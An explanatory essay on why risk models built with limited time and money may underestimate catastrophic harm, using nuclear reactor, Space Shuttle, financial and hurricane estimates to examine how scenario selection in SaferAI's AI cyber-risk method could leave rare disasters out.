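# Why risk models built with limited time and money underestimate catastrophes, and how to correct them for advanced AI

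## What a risk model is and what its tail is

A risk model is a structured estimate of what could go wrong, how likely each outcome is and how much harm it would do. Nuclear engineers, aircraft makers, banks and insurers have used risk models for decades. Researchers have only recently begun to build them for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The possible harms include AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and the loss of human control over an AI system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now asks developers to model these risks by "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) notes that the code does not define them.

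A careful risk model takes a lot of expert time to build. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, models AI-assisted cyberattacks. Experts often have to estimate tens of quantities for a model, most of them at five levels of AI capability. Finishing one model takes up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cybersecurity, and there are few such people. In the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine experts went through the group estimating procedure for a single scenario, and the team experimented with using language models as substitute estimators to cover more scenarios.

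Teams with less time and money than this have to simplify more. Their simplifications might only make the risk estimate less precise, or they might also make it too low, especially for the rare disasters that account for most of the harm.

### Scenarios, probabilities and consequences

Most of the field works from a definition by two American risk analysts. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? An answer to all three is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario (one described path from a cause to a harm), pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

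R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Each scenario is a category of events. "Pipe break", for instance, covers breaks of many sizes that do slightly different damage. The analyst has to define the categories so that no event falls into two of them.

Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat is far riskier than crossing it in a liner. The distinction matters for AI because developers mostly measure what their systems can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats scores on capability tests as inputs to a risk model. A high score on a hacking test describes the hazard, but not the probability of an attack or the damage it would do.

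No list of scenarios is ever complete. Critics had made this objection to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 estimate of accident risks at American nuclear plants. They were worried about accidents nobody had thought of, so careful analysis of the listed ones could not reassure them. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this criticism of the method but rejected the conclusion that the country should not build reactors, since a risk analysis of any alternative would also have an incomplete list. They proposed adding one more category, sₙ₊₁ with n = N, for every scenario not otherwise on the list. The dispute then becomes about the probability of that category. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet, because any scenario that had happened would be listed separately. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence,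 converts that observation into an estimate.

The rarer a missing scenario is, the weaker a record without surprises is as evidence against it. If plants have run for a combined 1,000 years without a surprise, an analyst can all but rule out surprises that come once in 100 years, because the chance of such a record would then be below 1 in 20,000. If surprises came once in 10,000 years, the chance would be about 90%, so the record is almost no evidence against them. A new technology has few years of operation to count. Kaplan and Garrick also give a method for estimating only the frequency of the extra category, not its damage, which matters at least as much for a catastrophe.

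The category is still standard teaching, for example in TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, but modelers do not always use it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber model does not include every route to a successful attack. The model has a leak term, which is the probability reserved for routes it does not spell out, but they set it to zero for simplicity.

### Expected loss and the tail

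The expected loss is each scenario's probability times its damage, added up over all scenarios. It equals the average harm per year over a very long run of years. An example with four classes of event is enough to show how it behaves. The example assumes that at most one event happens in a year, and its losses can be in any unit, such as lives or millions of dollars.

| Class of event | Chance in a year | Loss | Share of expected loss | Chance in a year of a loss this large or larger |
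|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 11.11% |
| Occasional | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 1.11% |
| Rare | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.11% |
| Rarest | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| All classes | | | 11.3 | |

The expected loss is 11.3, of which the rarest class supplies 10. Leaving that class out of the model lowers the expected loss by 88%, to 1.3, but barely changes the chance of some loss in a given year, which falls from 11.11% to 11.10%. Someone who checked the shortened model against a century of records would have a 99% chance of finding no event of the missing class.

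The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom of the table. It gives the exceedance probability, which is the chance that harm in a given period is greater than a stated amount. For example, the chance of losing more than 500 in a year is 0.11%. Plotting these probabilities against damage gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve, which they regard as the risk itself. They thought the popular formula "probability times consequence" was misleading because it equates a small, frequent harm with a vast, rare one.

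In *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, the systems engineer Haimes (2006) makes the same objection with two investments, one of 1,000 with a 1 in 10 chance of success and one of 10 million with a 1 in 100,000 chance. Both contribute 100 to the expectation, but no investor would treat them alike. Haimes recommends reporting a second average that covers only the losses in the extreme range. In the four-class example, the average loss from an event in the two largest classes is 10,000, but it drops to 1,000 if the rarest class is left out.

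The tail of a distribution of harm consists of its rare, most severe outcomes. In a thin-tailed distribution, those outcomes are too infrequent or too limited in size to move the average much. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they are common enough to make up much of the average, as they do in the table. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, contrasts shark attacks with wildfires. A shark cannot usually attack many people at once, so the worst attacks add little to the total number of victims. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a small fraction of fires may account for most of the forest lost, and a guess about the size of the next one can be wrong by orders of magnitude. *A Survey of Approaches for Assessing and Managing the Risk of Extremes*, by Bier, Haimes and colleagues, adds that extreme events also lie outside a system's normal range of experience.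 Past data are therefore least informative about the tail.

Any claim about whether losses from AI have a heavy tail is partly a forecast. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest possible loss from one incident appears to be rising. Its most vivid evidence is that Anthropic's Mythos-class models, with their safeguards off, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The paper concludes that losses could become heavy-tailed if little effort goes into controlling extreme risks. This evidence is more about what the systems can do, and so about hazard, than about losses anyone has suffered, but it is a reason not to assume a thin tail.

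### Variation in the world and gaps in knowledge

Risk analysts call uncertainty about a loss aleatory when it comes from variation in the world and epistemic when it comes from the analyst's lack of knowledge. Even if a plant's accident rate is perfectly known, the number of accidents can still vary from year to year, and that uncertainty is aleatory. If the analyst does not know the rate, there is epistemic uncertainty as well. Kaplan and Garrick kept the two apart by using "frequency" for what repeated trials would show and "probability" for a state of knowledge. In one of their examples, a man in Los Angeles does not know that his enemies have put a rattlesnake in his mailbox, so he would say that reaching inside is not risky, while anyone who knew about the snake would say that it is.

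Aven (2010) explains that for a one-off situation, the only probability available is the analyst's own degree of belief. When similar situations recur, there is also a frequency, usually unknown, and the analyst's probabilities then describe uncertainty about it. A single risk curve cannot show this uncertainty, so Kaplan and Garrick replaced it with a family of curves, each with a confidence level. For each level of damage, the 90% curve gives a frequency that the analyst is 90% confident the true frequency does not exceed.

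This distinction changes the expected loss. Suppose the analyst in the four-class example thinks the rarest event is equally likely to have a frequency of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The midpoint in powers of ten is 1 in 10,000, the figure in the table. But the average of the two frequencies is about 1 in 2,000, which raises the expected loss from 11.3 to 51.8. An analyst in a hurry who uses the midpoint therefore misses nearly four-fifths of the expected loss, even if the model omits no scenarios.

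Modellers can also account for gaps in knowledge but leave out the variation in outcomes. Murray and colleagues asked experts for a most likely value and a range for each quantity, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a model's inputs at random many times to compute a distribution of results. The ranges cover the experts' uncertainty about the average but not the spread of individual outcomes around it. Murray and colleagues expect this to understate the total risk where tails are heavy, and they advise modelling tail risks separately. If the experts had the averages right, the expected loss would still be correct, but the exceedance probabilities for the largest losses would be too low.

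### The claim that scarce resources bias the estimate

Touzet and colleagues write that risk modelling "might" underestimate potential catastrophes when time or other resources are short. They support this one-sentence claim with citations but no measurements. One of the citations is to Haimes, but in a different work, *Risk of Extreme Events and the Fallacy of the Expected Value* (1992), Haimes wrote that risk assessments often underestimate extreme events because they average them together with minor ones. Even a well-funded team makes this error if it reports only an expected loss.

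The testable claim is that the less time, money and expertise go into a risk model, the more it underestimates catastrophic harm, on average. Analysts can check this for old technologies by comparing estimates with what later happened. For catastrophes that have never happened, the closest substitute for the true value is the estimate that a full analysis of the same risk would reach.

The words "on average" make this a strong claim, because scarce data alone can make most estimates too low without biasing them. If many analysts each estimated the expected loss in the four-class example from a different 20 years of records, about 98 in 100 would see no event from the two largest classes, and their estimates would be too low. The other two would see a huge loss, and their estimates would be several times or several hundred times too high. The average of all the estimates would be exactly 11.3,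 the true expected loss. The estimates would be biased only if something else pushed them in one direction, such as analysts discarding the one huge loss as a freak event or assigning zero probability to a class because they saw no events from it.

Limited time and money could introduce such a bias at almost any step. Analysts may include only familiar scenarios and make no allowance for the rest. They may treat the steps of a scenario as independent even though one fact, such as a very capable attacker, would make all of them likely at once. Experts in a hurry may give ranges that are too narrow. Analysts may estimate damage from only a few years of ordinary losses. Testers may run an AI system a few hundred times, see no failure and enter a failure rate of zero. Finally, everyone may trust the model's output as if the model could not be wrong.

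Leaving scenarios out of a risk model tends to lower its estimate, because a missing scenario adds no harm to the total. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 22 experts, warn that a partial set of scenarios "may systematically underestimate the aggregate threat", and that many current methods may in effect produce lower-bound estimates. Other shortcuts can lead to overestimates. Jackson and colleagues also say that ignoring the interactions between attackers, targets and defences can push estimates in either direction. For example, a model in which defenders never respond to an attack will overstate the damage. Touzet and colleagues point out that experts may overrate a dramatic recent failure or a much-discussed theoretical danger because it comes readily to mind. A quick elicitation gives them little chance to correct for this. Whether the overall estimate is too high or too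 low is therefore an empirical question.

People often confuse this claim with two others. One is that the public ignores rare dangers. That concerns attitudes, and it could be true or false regardless of how accurate professional models are. The other is that catastrophe is likely. A model can understate a risk tenfold and the corrected figure can still be small. In the four-class example, the rarest event occurs in only one year out of 10,000, yet leaving it out produces an error of 88%.

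## How estimates of rare disasters have compared with what happened

Nuclear regulators, NASA, banks and insurers have all estimated the risk of disasters that later happened. An estimate that proved too low supports the claim that scarce resources lead to underestimates only if the people who made it lacked time, money or expertise. They may instead have had an incentive to report a low number, or nobody may have known enough to do better, however much they spent.

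### Nuclear reactors

The first official American estimate of a reactor disaster was made quickly. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts for the probability, which they put at around 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact probability, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

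In 1975, the year it took over the regulation of American nuclear plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a far more expensive estimate, the *Reactor Safety Study*, which took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The team drew event trees, which trace what can follow an initial failure depending on which safety systems work, and fault trees, which work back from the failure of a system to the pumps, valves and operator errors that could cause it. The trees let them calculate the probability of an accident that had never happened by using the failure rates of individual parts, which had failed often. They put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and gave their accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. They thought it unlikely that they had overlooked an accident that would significantly change the overall risk.

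The extra money did not raise the estimate for the worst accidents. The largest accident in the study would kill 3,300 people, about as many as the worst case estimated in 1957, but the study put its probability at one in a billion per reactor-year, a thousand times lower than the polled experts' figure. No reactor accident has killed that many people in the short term, so nobody can say which probability was more accurate.

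In September 1978 a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported on its review of the study. According to the NRC's statement on the review, Lewis (1979) and six colleagues could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, questionable statistics and the study team's inability to quantify common causes, meaning single facts that make several failures likely at once. The NRC accepted these findings and stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable.

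Error bounds that are too narrow also make the expected frequency too low. Suppose the estimate has a lognormal distribution, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 1 in 20,000. If the 90% range extends a factor of five either side of the median, the expected frequency is 1.6 times the median. If the range should extend a factor of 30 either side, the expected frequency is 8.5 times the median.

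In March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC then began to study precursors, events that could have led to core damage if something else had also gone wrong. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes how analysts searched about 19,400 plant reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors and estimated how likely each had been to end in severe core damage. From these they estimated a frequency of 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, 46 times the 1975 figure for core melt. For 1980 and 1981, the same method gave 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, about three times the 1975 figure.

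The factor of 46 is weak evidence. The analysts used crude generic models of the plants, and the period they studied ends in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. An NRC summary lists three major events behind the estimate: that accident, an instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant, and a cable fire. Plants also changed quickly after 1979. Sattison attributes the later drop partly to more reliable systems and added protection, and warns against inferring overall trends from the programme's reports because its methods kept changing.

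Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count three commercial accidents with core melting (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the 1975 estimate. They also note that the first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the estimate, and conclude that the true risk in 1975 was four to ten times the stated one. The tenfold figure is inflated because the count behind it stops just after an accident.

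### How much three accidents prove

If accidents happen independently at a constant rate λ, the number in T reactor-years follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = λT:

P(k accidents) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!

At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, 15,000 reactor-years would produce 0.75 accidents on average. The chance of three or more would be about 4%, so three accidents are evidence against the estimate but do not refute it. At 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's factor-of-five range, the chance of three or more is 72%. Exactly three accidents are about six times as likely at that rate as at 1 in 20,000, so an analyst who had given the two rates equal odds should now consider the higher one about six times as probable.

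The result depends heavily on what the analyst counts. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, and counting them separately makes five accidents, which have a chance of only 0.1% at the 1975 rate. But one tsunami disabled all three reactors, so the meltdowns were not independent. Another 5,000 reactor-years without a core melt would raise the 4% to 8%. The study also covered only American designs. American plants had accumulated roughly 4,000 reactor-years by the mid-2010s, with one core melt. The study's rate implied 0.2 core melts over that period and an 18% chance of at least one.

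*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a 2016 NRC report by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, compares several accident frequencies that researchers had calculated from worldwide accident counts. These range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year, largely because one researcher counted three accidents and another eleven, and some looked only at certain reactor types. One estimate, based on three accidents, has a 95% interval of about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 1,600, so the 1975 figure is just inside it. Siu and colleagues object that all such counts ignore decades of safety improvements and treat different plants as interchangeable, even though modelled risks differ more than tenfold within the United States. The objection is sound and weakens the comparison, but it does not show that the 1975 figure was right.

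Nuclear risk models have estimated the failure rates of individual components better than total risk. Siu and colleagues report that the component failure rates in later NRC and plant studies broadly agreed with operating experience. But early models left out whole classes of accident. The 1975 study gave only a cursory analysis of a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant that year, and detailed fire models came later. American regulators took up accidents during shutdown only after a French study found that, under some conditions, these could contribute about as much risk as accidents at full power. Benjamin and colleagues also note that the 1975 study had not allowed for the poor control-room instruments at Three Mile Island, and that the operators' actions at Chernobyl were beyond the scope of existing risk analyses. Without those two accidents, the accident rate is 1 in 15,000, close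 to the original estimate.

The study probably missed these routes mainly because nobody yet knew how to model them. Scarce resources are a weaker explanation, since the study had a large staff and three years. Incentives also affected how the team reported its results. According to an NRC history of the study, some officials wanted to use the method to prove that reactors were safe, and the team presented its low probabilities with more assurance than they deserved.

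### The Space Shuttle

NASA's official estimates greatly understated the risk of losing a Space Shuttle. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the 1986 report on the loss of the shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

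The shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. By the Poisson calculation, the two shuttle estimates differ far more in how well they fit the record than the nuclear ones do.

| Estimate | Exposure | Expected losses | Actual losses | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1 in 20,000 | 15,000 reactor-years | 0.75 | 3 | 4% |
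| Same, top of its range, 1 in 4,000 | 15,000 reactor-years | 3.75 | 3 | 72% |
| Shuttle engineers, 1 in 100 | 135 flights | 1.35 | 2 | 39% |
| Shuttle managers, 1 in 100,000 | 135 flights | 0.00135 | 2 | about 1 in a million |

Accounts of the official figure differ. In the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's director of shuttle operations, said the agency's estimate before Challenger had been 1 in 10,000. Even at that rate, the chance of two losses would have been only about 1 in 11,000.

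NASA could have seen that these numbers were too low without an expensive study. Feynman reports that a range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Each shuttle used two such rockets. Feynman thought that special care might bring the rate for one rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, adds that an earlier NASA-sponsored study had found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40. NASA set this aside and assumed a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. According to the Air Force, the study had disregarded its own data, "apparently per sponsor direction".

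Managers also treated past success as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals between the booster's sections, in one case by a third of the seal's radius. Because a seal in an experiment had failed only when cut three times as deep, managers claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that engineers had not designed the seals to erode, so any erosion was a warning.

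After the Columbia accident, NASA estimated what the risk had been at each stage of the shuttle programme. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the agency's latest risk model to the shuttle's earlier designs and found that the risk had barely fallen over the first 25 flights. It fell substantially only after accidents had exposed its main causes. Early results reported by collectSPACE put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, so even the engineers had underestimated it about tenfold.

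These later figures may be too high. If they were right, NASA had only a 7% chance of reaching Challenger's last flight, the 25th, without losing a shuttle. Hamlin also acknowledges that risks look obvious after 30 years.

With that caution, the error can be roughly divided between ignorance and incentives. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before the Challenger accident, the risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have given from the knowledge of the time. If the true risk was 1 in 10, a well-funded and honest team would have reported about 1 in 50. Ignorance accounts for that factor of five. Incentives account for most of the remaining factor of 2,000, between 1 in 50 and the official 1 in 100,000, because the booster record already contradicted the official figure. Shortage of money may have contributed indirectly. Jones writes that the programme was unpopular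 and often under threat, so NASA had to inflate its promises to keep support. In that case, the shortage was in the budget for the shuttle, not for analysing its risks.

### Financial losses and Hurricane Andrew

In August 2007, several large investment funds that traded using computer models lost heavily within days. David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that the bank had seen moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. A standard deviation measures the typical size of a daily swing. If daily returns follow a normal distribution, a loss of at least 25 standard deviations has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸ on any given day, so it should happen less than once in 10¹³⁵ years.

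Bad luck is not a credible explanation for this. If the bank's data came from a calm period and understated the typical swing by a factor of ten, the same loss was only 2.5 standard deviations, which a normal distribution produces about once in 160 trading days. The usual account of that week is that many funds held similar positions and had to sell at the same time, and past prices gave little sign of this risk. The economist John Kay (2015) argues in *It's too risky to rely on financial risk models* that extreme outcomes come much more often from "off-model" events than from tiny probabilities coming true. Kay concludes that most risk models are unsuitable for protecting a bank against catastrophic failure, even though that is their main purpose. This argument also fits the nuclear and shuttle accidents, since most of them happened in ways that the models had omitted or given too little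 weight.

Goldman Sachs could afford as much risk analysis as it wanted. Its models failed because the data did not cover the situation, and perhaps because a low risk figure lets a trading firm take larger positions. The episode is therefore evidence that financial models understate the risk of extreme losses, but not that they do so for lack of resources.

Hurricane Andrew hit the area south of Miami in August 1992 and cost insurers about $15 billion, far more than most had planned for, and several became insolvent. Many insurers had judged hurricane risk from the claims of the previous few decades, when few severe storms had struck Florida's cities. A more expensive method already existed, in which a computer simulates thousands of possible storms and the damage each would do to insured buildings. One modelling firm, AIR, told its clients within hours of landfall that losses could exceed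 $13 billion.

The catastrophe models of the time were also incomplete, making little allowance for demand surge (the rise in the cost of builders and materials after a disaster) or for houses that did not meet the building code. Even so, the detailed method gave a much better estimate than the cheap one, as we would expect if limited resources lead to underestimates. But large insurers could have paid for the better estimate before the storm, so habit and competition to offer low premiums probably mattered at least as much as lack of money.

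The trade publication PropertyCasualty360 reported in June 2026 that some of the largest catastrophe modelling firms skip poorer parts of the world because of the expense. Insurers who rely on those firms get no estimates for those regions, and if they treat missing estimates as zero risk, their estimates of total risk will be too low.

### Estimates that were too high

Some estimates overstated the risk by just as much. Jones describes a NASA analysis from the Apollo programme that put the chance of success below 5%. NASA then attempted seven Moon landings, succeeded in six and brought every crew home. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the probability of six or more successes would have been about 1 in 10 million. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) explain that analysts greatly overestimated some of Apollo's failure probabilities because they had used conservative figures for the subsystems.

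Limited time and money can also lead analysts to overestimate risk, because cautious figures compound when a system needs all its parts to work. Suppose a spacecraft has 20 essential subsystems, each with a 1% chance of failing, which gives it an 82% chance of success. If an analyst cautiously enters 10% for each subsystem, the calculated chance falls to 12%. An analyst short of time is likely to use such figures because a safe upper limit is quicker to find than a realistic value.

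Early nuclear models also contained overestimates. Siu and colleagues report that experts' estimates of how often accident sequences would begin were higher than the frequencies in later operating data. The 1975 team thought that earlier studies had deliberately maximised the consequences of an accident, and some engineers believed that the 1975 study itself was too pessimistic. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology* named after the study's report number, compared the study's core-melt probability with the experience of commercial and US Navy reactors and concluded that the probability "cannot be an underestimation". The later accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima show at least that "cannot" was too strong.

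High estimates can also look wrong because people acted on them. Jones credits Apollo's success partly to its engineers' awareness of the danger, which led to cautious designs and meticulous operations. The 5% figure may overstate the risk of the spacecraft that flew but be less unreasonable for the one engineers first planned. NASA's administrator reacted to such numbers by stopping the analyses, fearing they would do "irreparable harm". Jones argues that this decision left the shuttle's designers without a realistic view of its risks.

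### The problem of selecting cases by outcome

Journalists, commissions and researchers mostly re-examine a risk estimate after a disaster, which would make estimates look too low even if they were accurate on average. If 100 technologies each had a correctly estimated 1 in 100 chance of disaster over some period, about one would have a disaster, and an inquiry would find that experts had called the disaster very unlikely. Nobody would investigate the other 99. Choosing which industry to examine can create the same bias. Among 25 industries with accurate estimates, about one should have a record as bad as the 4% result for nuclear power.

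Selecting cases in which disaster struck cannot explain the size of the shuttle managers' error or the losses of 25 standard deviations. At the managers' rate, about one shuttle programme in a million would be expected to lose two vehicles in 135 flights. These cases show that particular estimates were badly wrong, but not how often such errors happen, because nobody has a matching list of estimates that were not followed by a disaster.

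Overestimates are much harder to find, because a period without accidents is weak evidence about the rate of rare events. If analysts put the chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000 per year when it is 1 in 10,000, 50 years without an accident are about as likely at either rate. An underestimate by the same factor can end in a disaster that everyone notices. Jones finds a related distortion in the shuttle inquiries, which made the causes look obvious in hindsight and neglected the base rate of roughly one loss per 100 launches.

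A fairer test is to take every estimate of a certain kind, whatever happened afterwards, and compare the total number of predicted events with the total observed. The NRC's comparisons of component failure rates come close to this and showed broad agreement. But components fail often enough to provide data, whereas the same test for catastrophes would need thousands of years of operation or a very large number of similar systems.

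### Evidence on time pressure and effort

None of the main cases isolates the effect of scarce resources, but Benjamin and colleagues' comparison of launch vehicles comes closest. They divided each vehicle's early failure risk into known risks and risks that its builders did not know about or underrated. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which were developed under extreme time pressure, the total was about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas, developed under moderately strong pressure, it was about three times the known risk. For Delta, which improved on an existing rocket, the total and the known risk were about equal. From these results and the shuttle's, they suggest that the missed risk is about as large as the known risk in an unhurried project that puts safety first, and up to nine times as large in an extremely rushed one.

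The pattern fits the claim, but the comparison covers only a few vehicles, and they differed in more than time pressure. Delta, for example, faced little time pressure but also used proven parts. The pressure also applied to building the rockets, and a rushed rocket may contain more defects however much time its risk analysts have. Benjamin and colleagues inferred the known risk of the older rockets from the later part of their failure records rather than from actual forecasts. The ratios therefore measure how much builders had left to learn, which is related to but different from the error of a hurried risk model.

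A closer test would compare quick and thorough analyses of the same system. Benjamin and colleagues plot several such analyses for the shuttle. A limited-scope study in 1998 estimated the chance of losing the crew at 1 in 234 per flight, while versions of the later full-scope model gave estimates from 1 in 161 to 1 in 90. This difference is consistent with the claim that quick analyses underestimate risk. However, another limited-scope study gave 1 in 131, within the full-scope range. The full-scope model also incorporated what NASA had learned from the Columbia accident, so at least part of the difference came from new evidence rather than greater effort.

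## Choosing scenarios and dividing a limited budget among them

Most of the reactor and shuttle accidents happened in ways that analysts had left out of their models or barely examined. How much such omissions lower an estimate depends on how analysts choose which scenarios to drop and whether they add anything to the total to account for them.

### SaferAI's six-step method

SaferAI's method for modelling AI risks, which Murray and colleagues published in December 2025, has six steps:

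1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate. For a cyberattack these are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI (the baseline).
4. For each quantity, choose a relevant measurement of AI capability, which for now usually means a benchmark score.
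5. Ask experts what each quantity would be if attackers had an AI system with a given score. The increase over the baseline is the uplift.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation into a distribution of annual damage.

Multiplying the four quantities in step 2 gives a scenario's expected loss. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is then $50 million a year. If AI raises each quantity by 50%, the expected loss rises about fivefold, to $253 million.

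Most of the expert time goes into the later steps, but none of them can bring back a scenario that the team dropped in the first step.

### How 560 combinations became nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues describe a cyberattack by its actor, its target and its vector, meaning the type of attack. They classify actors on a five-level scale from the think tank RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable state hackers on top-priority operations. The targets are sectors on official American and British lists of critical infrastructure, such as energy and healthcare. The seven vectors, such as phishing and malware, come from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. With the 16 sectors on the American list, there are 5 × 16 × 7 = 560 combinations.

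Each model could take up to a month of expert time, so nobody could study them all. In the cyber study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the team merged the sectors into four groups and replaced the seven vectors with fuller descriptions of attacks, since phishing, for instance, is only one stage of an attack. They then favoured scenarios that had been common in the past and removed near-duplicates, unrealistic scenarios, and those in which they expected AI to make little difference, which left nine.

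| Group of targets | Sectors named | Scenarios modelled |
|---|---|---|
| Financially attractive and rich in data | Finance, healthcare, commercial facilities, information technology | Six: phishing, data theft, selling access to hacked networks, denial of service, ransomware against small firms, ransomware against large firms |
| Dependent on industrial control systems | Energy, water, chemicals, critical manufacturing | Two: sabotage of a small facility, sabotage of a large one |
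| Of interest to states | Defence industry, government, communications | One: espionage |
| Logistics | Transport, emergency services | None |

Several of the gaps are in areas where one would expect the most extreme losses. No scenario covers transport or the emergency services. The most capable state hackers appear only as spies, not as saboteurs. The four groups do not name three of the 16 American critical infrastructure sectors: dams, nuclear facilities, and food and agriculture. For simplicity, the study counts harm only in dollars, although it acknowledges that attacks on infrastructure can kill people.

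The team chose the nine as representatives and did not claim that they cover all cyber risk. A model of ransomware against one kind of firm can stand for many similar attacks if someone scales its result up to the whole class, but there is no result to scale up for a class without a representative. Murray and colleagues say that anyone who wants to set a risk threshold with such models must first work out how each scenario relates to the class it represents.

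Some filters are more likely than others to exclude rare catastrophes. Removing near-duplicates is harmless as long as the frequency assigned to the remaining scenario includes the frequencies of those it replaced. Dropping scenarios in which AI makes little difference suits a study of the risk that AI adds, although the team has to guess part of the answer before doing the analysis. Favouring the kinds of scenario that have been common in the past is more dangerous, because it makes any catastrophe that has never happened less likely to be selected.

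The realism filter can also exclude scenarios that AI might make realistic. The cyber study's example of an unrealistic scenario is a hobbyist attacking critical infrastructure. That is fair for the baseline, but AI might change it, and the exercise is meant to measure such changes. The team partly addressed this by modelling ransomware and sabotage in pairs, with a small and a large target, to see whether AI helps attackers take on better-defended victims. However, both scenarios in a pair have attackers of the same level, and hobbyists appear only in the phishing scenario.

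### The case for the filter

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours historically common scenarios, though they included a few novel elements for diversity. Experts had suggested to them that AI might produce attacks in which every element is new, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with an AI worm (a program that spreads by itself). They defend favouring common scenarios by pointing out that their estimates cover only the next 12 months, when novel scenarios are probably "a fairly small part of the risk universe".

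This argument about frequency is reasonable, but it is not enough to determine how much of the harm is missing. In the earlier four-class example, the rarest class accounts for less than 0.1% of events but most of the expected loss. To justify leaving novel scenarios out of a total, a modeler would also have to argue that they are not much more severe than familiar ones.

The 12-month limit also helps only if someone redoes the list every year. The experts at the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling doubted this would happen. Jackson and colleagues report that participants worried that both risk modelling and AI evaluation have too few resources to keep up with novel risks.

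Murray and colleagues would have liked to produce a single figure for total risk. They found that experts could make credible estimates only for very detailed scenarios, so they "had to sacrifice some breadth for depth". A detailed model can show which step of an attack is hardest and where a defence would help most, but it contributes little to an estimate of total risk if most of the risk lies in scenarios nobody modelled.

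This is why the workshop warned that current methods may give only lower bounds. Jackson and colleagues add that there is no objective standard for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has established lists of attack types, and is harder still for loss of control over an AI system, which has no historical analogue. They think lower bounds are good enough for finding the main routes to harm or comparing safety measures, but less suitable for setting a threshold or assuring safety.

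An incomplete model gives a lower bound on the total risk only if its estimates for the included scenarios are not too high. If a model includes nine scenarios that cover half the risk and overestimates each threefold, its total will be 50% above the true risk.

Omitting a scenario can also reverse a comparison of safety measures. Suppose measure A prevents $30 million a year in ransomware losses and measure B prevents $20 million, so A looks better in the model. Suppose also that the model omits an attack on the power grid with an expected loss of $40 million a year. If B would halve that loss and A would not reduce it, B is the better measure because it prevents $40 million a year in total.

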